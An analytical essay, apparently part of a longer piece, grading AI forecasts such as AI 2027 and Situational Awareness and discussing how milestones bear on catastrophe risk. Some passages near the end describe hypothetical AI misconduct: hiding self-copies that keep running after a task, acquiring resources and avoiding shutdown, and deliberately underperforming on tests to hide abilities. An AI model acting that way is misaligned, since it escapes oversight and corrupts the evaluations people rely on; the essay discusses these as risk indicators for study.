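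That is a sensible reason, but the choice of average affects the date. If the pace stays constant, an event that comes m months after April 2025 in the story really comes m ÷ pace months after it. Lifland and Kokotajlo treated the story's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, as filling the year 2027. It therefore begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
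|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | February headline | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 84% | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

They expected the pace to slow, because companies can't keep adding chips and staff as quickly as they did in 2025. Allowing for the slowdown moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In July 2026 they added a note that newer data put the pace at "more like 75%", and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90%. Part of the rise may have come from dropping some expired predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when estimating the present pace, but an assessment of how reliable the scenario was should include them.

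### When the measure itself changes

One of the benchmark predictions was for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85%. The best score by then was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. OpenAI has since said that the test has flaws and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. The prediction still failed, but these problems make the failure weaker evidence about how well AI could write software.

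The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. *AI 2027* was published with a curve of future time horizons that contained an error and didn't match the output of the group's own model. Progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by that curve, but 104% of the pace in a typical model simulation that reached superhuman coding in March 2027. The second number is more useful for judging whether the reasoning behind the model was sound. But readers in April 2025 saw the published curve, and letting forecasters choose afterwards which version to grade gives them too much freedom.

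The group had the most trouble estimating coding uplift and a broader measure, the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. When it wrote *AI 2027*, nobody had run a good experiment on this. In a later randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The group then lowered its estimate of the uplift at the start of the story. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of that year.

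Suppose a forecaster thinks the uplift is 1.3 and predicts 1.5 by the end of the year. Better evidence then shows that it began at 1.1 and rose to 1.3. Progress was 0% of the predicted pace if measured from the original estimate of 1.3, but 100% if measured from the corrected starting point of 1.1. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project wrote that its scenario had "arguably" received an unfairly harsh grade for this reason. The objection is fair with respect to the speed of progress, but the level matters too, since an uplift that starts lower must grow more to reach the same level.

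The group's biggest numerical miss in the August grading was on public interest. The story predicted that more people would name AI as an important issue in a particular survey, but the number didn't rise. Lifland and colleagues wondered if they should have chosen a different measure, because AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year earlier. A reader answered that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so the survey deserved more trust than their impression. Another conclusion from the exchange was that this prediction shouldn't affect a forecast of dates, since public attention doesn't make AI more capable.

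### Grading the story in words

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptions of 2025 to be on track. AI agents did appear as personal assistants that few people used, while coding agents became much more useful. Some successes were easy. For example, the story's account of how companies train a chatbot to follow a written list of principles was already true when the story came out, as its authors acknowledged.

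The authors also recorded misses. In the story, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real American leaders were within about two months of one another. The story also has AI products no longer behaving as shockingly as some did in 2023 and 2024, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors called this only a potential counterexample, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and Grok's was partly provoked.

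A reader found a more awkward problem with the text for late 2025, much of which describes Agent-1, the fictional company's new model. According to the group's graph, Agent-1 should have had a time horizon of between a week and a month of work at an 80% success rate, which no real model came near in 2025. The reader asked how statements about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if nobody had built anything like it. The likely reason is that statements such as "good at many things but great at helping with AI research" also fit a much weaker system.

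The early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", held up well, but the mid-2026 chapter did not. In it, the Chinese government starts to take AI seriously, merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of this by August. They thought the story was about right to predict that Chinese models would be six months behind and that China would have about 12% of the world's AI computing power. They were less satisfied with its prediction that the leading American company would by then be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal staff.

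### Checks by other people

Outsiders' conclusions differ less than they seem to. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and put progress about one month behind the story. A one-month delay in the six months since publication is a pace of about 83%, which is closer to 65% than it sounds. The post also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* was less favourable, though a reader objected that one of the main tests of computer use had serious grading problems.

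Both checks came early, when a single product launch could change the result. Like the authors' own grades, they found real events somewhat behind the story. Nobody has shown that the authors graded themselves far too generously on the numbers, but they did choose the categories, the averages and, in August, which predictions to keep.

### Nineteen months of revisions

The group's forecasts of future milestones moved a great deal more than its grades did. Newspapers often describe these as changes to one date for "AGI", but they are for several milestones. The superhuman coder of 2025 is a slightly more demanding version of the Automated Coder. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every mental task:

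| Published | Superhuman coder or Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | More capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, the story | March 2027 | | Superintelligence, early 2028 |
| April 2025, Lifland's median | 2030 | | |
| December 2025, model | May 2031 | | Superintelligence, July 2034 |
| January 2026, medians | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | | |
| April 2026, medians | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | | |
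| August 2026, medians | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Kokotajlo end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | | Likely in 2027, according to all of them | TED-AI before 2028, 35 to 65% |

The row for the December model comes from 一色 (2026), *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, a Japanese trade article reporting that the group had pushed its dates back by about four years. That figure exaggerates how much the forecasters' own views had changed. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had been 2030 from the start, because he distrusted the first model and chose a later date than it produced.

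*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before AI could do all the coding.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier again, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The time horizons of new models had stayed on their fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. If ten doublings remained, that change alone would bring the date 15 months closer. The group also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies, some of whom had expected automation even sooner and still held that view.

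### The reversal of November 2026

Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Lifland's earlier median estimate was about 2030.

The change rested mainly on one number. From METR's estimates of a doubled pace and an 80% share for AI, the group concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. There is more than one way to combine METR's figures, but the result is similar. If AI supplied 80% of the added speed, the pace without it would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI's contribution is:

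2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67

If the 80% is a share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would put that contribution between about 1.2 and somewhat above 2, so the evidence was compatible with a much less dramatic conclusion.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall AI progress was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The story's figure for the end of 2026 is higher, at 1.9, but it covers only the speedup AI gives to software research and leaves out progress from additional computing power. If software research produced half of all progress, speeding it up 1.9 times would raise the overall pace only to about 1.45. In February, uplift had been among the measures furthest behind the story, but nine months later a related measure was ahead of it.

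The group's August model had not expected this. Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave a chance of less than 4% that AI would be multiplying the pace by 1.7 or more in November 2026. The group then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
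| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much extra uplift each point on Epoch's index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson also pointed to 2027, provided that better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating.

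In the first method, the forecasters ran the August model many times with different assumptions, discarded every simulation that didn't reach an acceleration of about 1.7 in November, and looked at when the rest produced a Superhuman AI Researcher. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations reached that level, so his February date comes from an unusual minority. These simulations tend to share other features, such as an AI that already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. If something the model leaves out caused the real acceleration, those features and the date may be wrong. When the forecasters also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

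The other methods don't give independent confirmation, because METR's estimate, the staff surveys and the automation data all come from Anthropic. An error in the company's measurements, or a boost that only Anthropic had, could affect most of the table.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the news was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They considered changes to the model's parameters and structure as explanations for what went wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. Research taste is a plausible explanation. Halstead had said in August that the group wasn't tracking it as an indicator of dates, although early results from a test by P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. In the simulations that remained in November, research taste also tended to be better than the group had expected.

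### Honest updating, or a model that follows the news

The forecasters arguably did what they should. They published their assumptions, moved their dates later when critics found errors and earlier when progress sped up, and admitted in November that their model had not predicted what happened. In February they had also listed the indicators they would watch during 2026, beginning with studies of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's report, which came later, was such a study.

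The less flattering reading is that the model added little to the latest result. In 2025 its dates moved later, largely because the group expected less help from AI in research, and in 2026 they moved earlier, largely because AI was helping more. The group's November list of methods also left out time horizons and revenue, two of the three methods from August.

The August model still counted for a lot in November. Someone who put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration at 4% would be giving odds of 24 to 1 against it. To bring them to even odds, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely with that acceleration as without it. The report can hardly be such strong evidence, since METR itself would not be surprised by a much lower figure.

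But no forecaster should have fully trusted the 4%. Suppose Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of such an acceleration in that case. His overall probability would then have been about 9% (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3), and evidence ten times as likely with the acceleration as without it would be enough. This adjustment, which Ord and colleagues recommended for any calculated risk, makes the update much more reasonable, but it requires trusting the model a good deal less.

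Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but thought many people were "fixing their failure to update previously". Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. He also worried that some were now overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

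The table of forecasts gives his first complaint some support. A good forecast should be as likely to move one way as the other, because a forecaster who can foresee the next revision should make it immediately. From January to November the group moved its dates earlier three times in a row. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way 1 time in 4, so this is only weak evidence that the group was reacting too slowly.

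None of the median forecasts has resolved yet, so a revision doesn't prove that the earlier date was wrong. Kokotajlo's August date for the Automated Coder could still prove more accurate than the November forecast. So far, there is more reason to trust the group's description of near-term trends than its dates for milestones, because the trends ran at 65 to 90% of the story's pace while the medians shifted by years.

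### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI and ten months before *AI 2027* came out. He argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He measured how much computing power, algorithms and the ways people use models had improved between GPT-2 and GPT-4, then argued that a jump of similar size would follow by 2027. He had been far less confident about AI progress when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, giving only a 25% chance that systems able to threaten human power would be feasible by 2070.

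*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* set his date beside other people's. These are for different definitions of AGI, so the comparison is rough:

| Forecaster | Forecast for AGI |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk | By the end of 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2027 "strikingly plausible" |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | About 50% by 2030 |
| Samotsvety | About 28% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
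| Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher | About a decade away |

According to the scorecard, expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years, and the whole distribution moved towards Aschenbrenner's prediction. This counts in his favour, because his position was unpopular when he took it. But forecasters can move towards a date without it being right, since they read the same news and one another's essays. The scorecard's figures also need care, because it gives a 50% chance by 2040 for a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, while Grace and colleagues, who ran a survey of that size, reported 2047.

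The essay's main claim will be hard to grade even at the end of 2027. "Strikingly plausible" could mean a 20% chance or a 60% chance. If AGI doesn't arrive, the squared error is 0.04 in the first case and 0.36 in the second, so the score depends mostly on which probability the grader assigns to the phrase. Musk's date is firmer and will pass within weeks. METR's finding that people were still doing Anthropic's research counts against his prediction on most definitions.

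### Forecasters who expected too little

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey in which hundreds of people predicted benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion for the end of 2025. The typical respondent was slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicting a best score of 88% when the actual best was 81%. Respondents also overestimated how much the public would care about AI, but they predicted only about half the revenue that the leading companies earned.

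Epoch AI doubted that overshooting on some questions should lead forecasters as a whole to change their minds much. It found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, than people who expected it later. Benchmark results are therefore of some use as a test of the longer-range forecasts. The test is imperfect because someone who thinks benchmarks have little to do with real work can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that AGI is distant.

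By the autumn of 2026 the errors ran mostly the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by himself and others with events. Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he belongs to the LEAP panel, whose members made many of these forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
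|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
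| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On both benchmarks, Todd's forecast was higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. According to Todd, a listener would have done well to assume that what they predicted for the next six months would take six to eighteen months. Even *AI 2027* underestimated earnings. It had its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

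Todd gave two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one after a few doublings.

The five rows are weaker evidence than five independent failures would be, because a single surprise, such as the faster progress after 2024 continuing, would raise almost all of these numbers together. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Together, these results suggest that forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities more than its effects on society.

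The usual advice to trust people with a good record is harder to apply to AI. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on politics and economics, where predicting little change is often right. That habit made their forecasts about AI between 2024 and 2026 less accurate. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, and the same team's August model then predicted too little progress for November 2026.

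### Marking sceptics by the same rule

If scenario writers must answer for missed dates, people who said something would not happen should answer for their mistakes too. Many sceptical statements are hard to test because they have no deadline. 一色, for example, wrote that *AI 2027* had first struck him as close to fortune-telling, and that a simulation can hardly name the right month and year, which no event could refute. His view of ChatGPT was easier to test, and he admitted that he had thought the excitement excessive at the time and later recognised a major turning point.

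Sceptics' doubts were easier to test in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advances of 2026. Todd recounts that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October, AI had apparently solved hundreds of other open problems.

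Mathematicians may need years to validate the Navier–Stokes result, so it is too early to call Marcus's statement refuted. If the result holds up, and "pure fantasy" meant a chance of about 1%, his squared error would be 0.98. Todd, who is not a sceptic, had given 7% by the end of 2027, and his squared error would be 0.86. Marcus would have been badly wrong, but so would many of the more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, whose median date for a comparable achievement was about 2054.

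A reader of the February grading predicted that real progress would fall further behind *AI 2027* every year, because technologies mature and their growth levels off. The group has since raised its estimate of real progress from 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* to between 70 and 90%. Some of that rise comes from the change in what the group graded, and the prediction covered a span of years, so a slowdown in 2027 could still prove him right.

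Sceptics have also been right. Titotal and others said in 2025 that the group's first timelines model was unsound, and the group later replaced it. But finding flaws in a model that predicts an early date doesn't establish that the date is too early.

Careful wording doesn't prevent every dispute about whether a prediction came true. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten predictions that its author had made that January. One was that AI would not get a paper into a leading mathematics journal during the year. After a wave of new AI proofs, the author decided that this prediction had failed, but on a closer look found the case less clear. The author's forecast for time horizons, a simple number, looked too low by early March.

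### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The group's forecasts of when AI will reach each milestone depend on an assumption about slowdowns in development, and AI laboratories paused some of their training in 2026. Until August, Lifland and colleagues hadn't agreed on what they were forecasting. Their documentation implied that they had allowed for slowdowns unrelated to technical limits, but some of them assumed there would be none. They then decided that all their dates would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November the condition was "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

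Those two conditions give different results when pauses are short. If a company stops training for two weeks, development is no longer going as fast as is feasible, so a strict grader would have to leave the August forecasts unscored. The November forecasts would still count, because two weeks is not a substantial slowdown on a scale of years. Nobody has said where between two weeks and a year a pause becomes a substantial slowdown.

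The condition favours the forecasters if it doesn't specify how much pausing would break it. They can count a Superhuman AI Researcher that appears in 2027 despite some pauses as a success, and if none appears, they can say that the pauses broke the condition. A fair rule would extend the deadline by a stated amount for each pause. Setting that amount would still take judgement, because a company that halts its largest training run may keep doing research and lose less time than the pause lasts.

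A less obvious bias runs in the opposite direction, because people are most likely to slow AI development when progress is fast enough to frighten them. Suppose that in 50 of 100 possible worlds, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2027 if nobody intervened. Governments or companies slow development in 40 of those 50 worlds and in none of the others. That leaves 60 worlds where nobody intervened, and the AI arrives by the deadline in only ten of them, or 17%. A forecaster who correctly said 50% would look far too confident, because people intervened in most of the worlds where the AI would have arrived in time.

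One remedy is to publish two forecasts, one with the condition and one without. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of the milestone if nobody slows down, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 70% chance that nobody will. The forecast without conditions is then 45% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and anyone can score it whatever companies and governments do. Lifland and colleagues published only the conditional dates because they thought these were more informative than guesses about politics. Conditional dates are more informative for someone deciding whether to slow AI down, but they can't be scored cleanly if that person does slow it down.

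## Whether a milestone reached changes the odds of catastrophe

Even if events had matched *AI 2027* through the end of 2026, including every benchmark score and revenue figure, the prediction that AI will kill nearly everyone in 2030 would still be untested. The correct predictions might make that ending more believable, but how much more depends on whether someone who doesn't fear AI would have made them too.

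A milestone can also raise the risk directly, because a more capable AI system can do more damage. But in Carlsmith's calculation, raising the probability that dangerous systems are feasible to 100% increases the overall probability of catastrophe only from 5.1% to 7.9%. His other five probabilities would stay the same unless a system's behaviour gave him a reason to change them.

Many proposed milestones are mainly evidence about timing. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or automates more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI is a long way off. They also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk.

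### How strongly a success counts

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first view is right, divided by its probability if the second is right. To update a belief, multiply the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance to a pessimistic view, on which AI will cause a catastrophe, and 95% to a view on which it won't. The pessimistic view implies a 90% chance that AI will be able to do all of a company's coding by a certain date, and the other view implies 60%. If AI reaches the milestone by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The odds of catastrophe rise from 5:95 to 7.5:95, so the risk rises from 5% to about 7%.

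Missing the milestone would change the risk estimate more than reaching it. The ratio would be 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25, and the risk would fall to 1.3%. A pessimist who is confident about a milestone therefore loses more support if it is missed than they gain if it is reached. If the rival view belongs to an optimist who expects AI to cure most diseases by 2035, both sides may give the milestone a 90% chance, and reaching it should not change the risk estimate.

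Weak evidence from several milestones can add up. Three independent milestones, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimated risk from 5% to 15%, and ten would raise it to 75%. But AI milestones are far from independent. Once AI can do a company's coding, both views would expect it to earn a lot of money, perhaps with probabilities of 95% and 90%, so the ratio for that prediction is only about 1.06. A long list of correct predictions about AI progress may provide little more evidence about catastrophe than the first one.

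The invented figures below show how much better some other observations would separate the two views:

| Observation | Chance on the pessimistic view | Chance on the other view | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all of a company's coding | 90% | 60% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| AI systems hide copies of themselves and keep them running after their task is over, though nothing in the task called for it | 40% | 2% | 51% | 3.1% |
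| Engineers can read an AI's goals before releasing it, and the method keeps working on new generations | 5% | 40% | 0.7% | 7.7% |

The last two observations concern what AI systems do when they get the chance and whether people can control them. Both are much harder to define and check than a benchmark score, which may be why so many forecasts are about benchmarks.

### Whether good forecasters worry more

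Near-term questions might still be useful for testing forecasters. If those who predicted AI progress well also gave higher estimates of extinction risk, that would be a reason to take the higher estimates more seriously. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows such a check. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 169 participants' answers with the outcomes.

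Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
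| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by a ratio of 3.7 (8.6 ÷ 2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65, but this is too high because all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress. These ratios do not by themselves show that the experts' 3% for extinction also deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

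The results on climate technology are a reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

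Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

This rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one, because with 169 people a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to tell from chance. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of who would recognise a sudden break with the past. Worry might be more closely related to accuracy on AI questions alone than to accuracy on all questions, but four benchmark results are too few to establish that.

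More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, but AGI could exist for years without causing a catastrophe.

### What sceptics and worried experts expected to learn by 2030

In an adversarial collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts in April and May 2023, the institute asked participants more directly which events would change their minds. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

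According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate hardly changed, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited a development outside the debate, the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

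The two groups nearly agreed about the largest capability milestone. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The arrival of such an AI would therefore favour neither group's estimate of catastrophe, although those estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

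Smaller milestones also had little effect on estimates of the risk. Whether AI would speed up economic growth in the next few years, or write popular apps by itself, made no difference to the median estimate in either group. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. If that happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, both close to their final estimates in the study. If the proofs of 2026 meet the study's criterion, something both groups thought unlikely has happened, and it should barely affect their views on extinction.

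The best question for bringing the two sides together was about dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The calculation behind the 5% reduction in disagreement used a pair of participants whose result was typical:

| | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate | Gap |
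|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and the concerned participant gave 31.5%. The study combined these into 22%. Finding the abilities would widen the gap between the two participants' estimates of catastrophe. The gap would still narrow by about one point on average, but only because evaluators would probably find nothing, which would reassure the concerned participant.

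Other sceptics would respond much more to such a discovery. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. That is strong evidence, but the sceptic's estimate would still be far below the concerned group's. The same sceptic thought the discovery had only a 1% chance of happening.

Some of the concerned participants thought that finding these abilities by 2030 would be good news on balance, because it would mean the evaluations had worked and people had time to respond. Others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer than they had expected. So even an observation of dangerous behaviour can be ambiguous unless forecasters say beforehand how they would interpret it.

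For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If prominent safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group would change its own estimates a lot, while the median sceptic would not change theirs at all. Following trusted colleagues can be reasonable, since they may have learned something new, but it also means that two communities can watch the same events and still disagree.

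Much of the disagreement was about the timing and kind of outcome. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. The sceptics expected that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future around the year 2450, while the concerned group expected this around 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute also traced the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

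The study probably understates what people could learn by 2030. It asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together might change people's minds even if no single one would. Participants also spent only ten minutes on most of the questions. And the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the results may not apply to someone who puts the risk at 5% and isn't committed to either side.

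### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

Instead of asking which view a milestone supports, a modeller can try to calculate how much harm a new ability would cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to do this. They choose a scenario, break it into parts that people can estimate, and establish how much harm it would cause without AI. They then pick a benchmark that tests relevant skills, ask experts how an AI with a given score would change each part, and combine the answers. For attacks by people, the calculation has this form:

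expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the modellers use records of past attacks to describe a world without AI. They then select about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts to imagine an AI that can solve it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts use a version of the Delphi method to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a criminal group with full access to this AI could develop the malware it needs.

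These figures are invented, but the structure follows the method:

| Part of the scenario | Without AI | With an AI that can solve the chosen task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the company's network | 28% | 44% |
| Chance that the malware then works | 25% | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
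| **Successful attacks each year** | **14** | **about 63** |
| **Expected damage each year** | **$28 million** | **about $127 million** |

The criminals have two ways into the network, a deceptive email and a flaw in the company's software, and either is enough. Without AI, the email works 20% of the time and the flaw 10%, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. With AI, they work 30% and 20% of the time, which raises that chance to 44%.

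In this example, AI makes the expected damage about 4.5 times as large, because there are 1.8 times as many attempts and each is 2.5 times as likely to succeed. Someone who expects companies to defend themselves with AI can lower the 44% and see how the result changes. The full method uses a range for each estimate and repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, which gives the probability that damage will exceed a certain amount. When a company releases a new model, its benchmark score determines which set of estimates to use.

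The numbers still come mostly from judgement, but events can contradict them. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't rise, Murray and colleagues would take that as significant evidence against the model. One of their models predicts a substantial increase in a type of ransomware attack once AI systems master a benchmark called BountyBench. They think the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice, though it would be hard to prove which AI system caused it, because both AI and criminal methods keep changing.

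As a small test of their reviewers, they also sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given. He objected to all three. This is the result of testing a single reviewer, but it suggests that an expert can catch a bad estimate in a familiar field. It may not apply to estimates about AI takeovers, because nobody has comparable experience with those.

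### Why loss of control is harder to model

Biological weapons fit the method better than takeover does. People have tried to make such weapons, and the small number of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the risk without AI. Researchers can also compare how well two groups of volunteers do at laboratory tasks, one with access to an AI system and one without. Fewer experts understand both biology and AI than understand both computer security and AI, and a severe attack would have few precedents. But the modellers at least know who the attackers are and roughly what they have to do.

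Murray and colleagues believe their method can extend to loss of control but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They acknowledge that the step for estimating risk without AI works differently for loss of control, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of.

The number of attackers is harder to estimate. Criminals already want money, so modelling ransomware only requires an estimate of how much AI helps them. In a takeover the AI is the attacker, and the number of attempts depends on whether AI systems seek power. Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and their critics disagree mainly about whether they do, and a benchmark of skills doesn't measure it. An expert would have to estimate the number of attempts using the same kind of judgement that produces a p(doom).

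The method also assumes that benchmark scores are accurate. If an AI system deliberately did badly on tests, every estimate based on them would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other uncertainty in a model that included it. Deliberate underperformance is one concern among several for ransomware, but an AI planning to take over would have a particular reason to hide its abilities.

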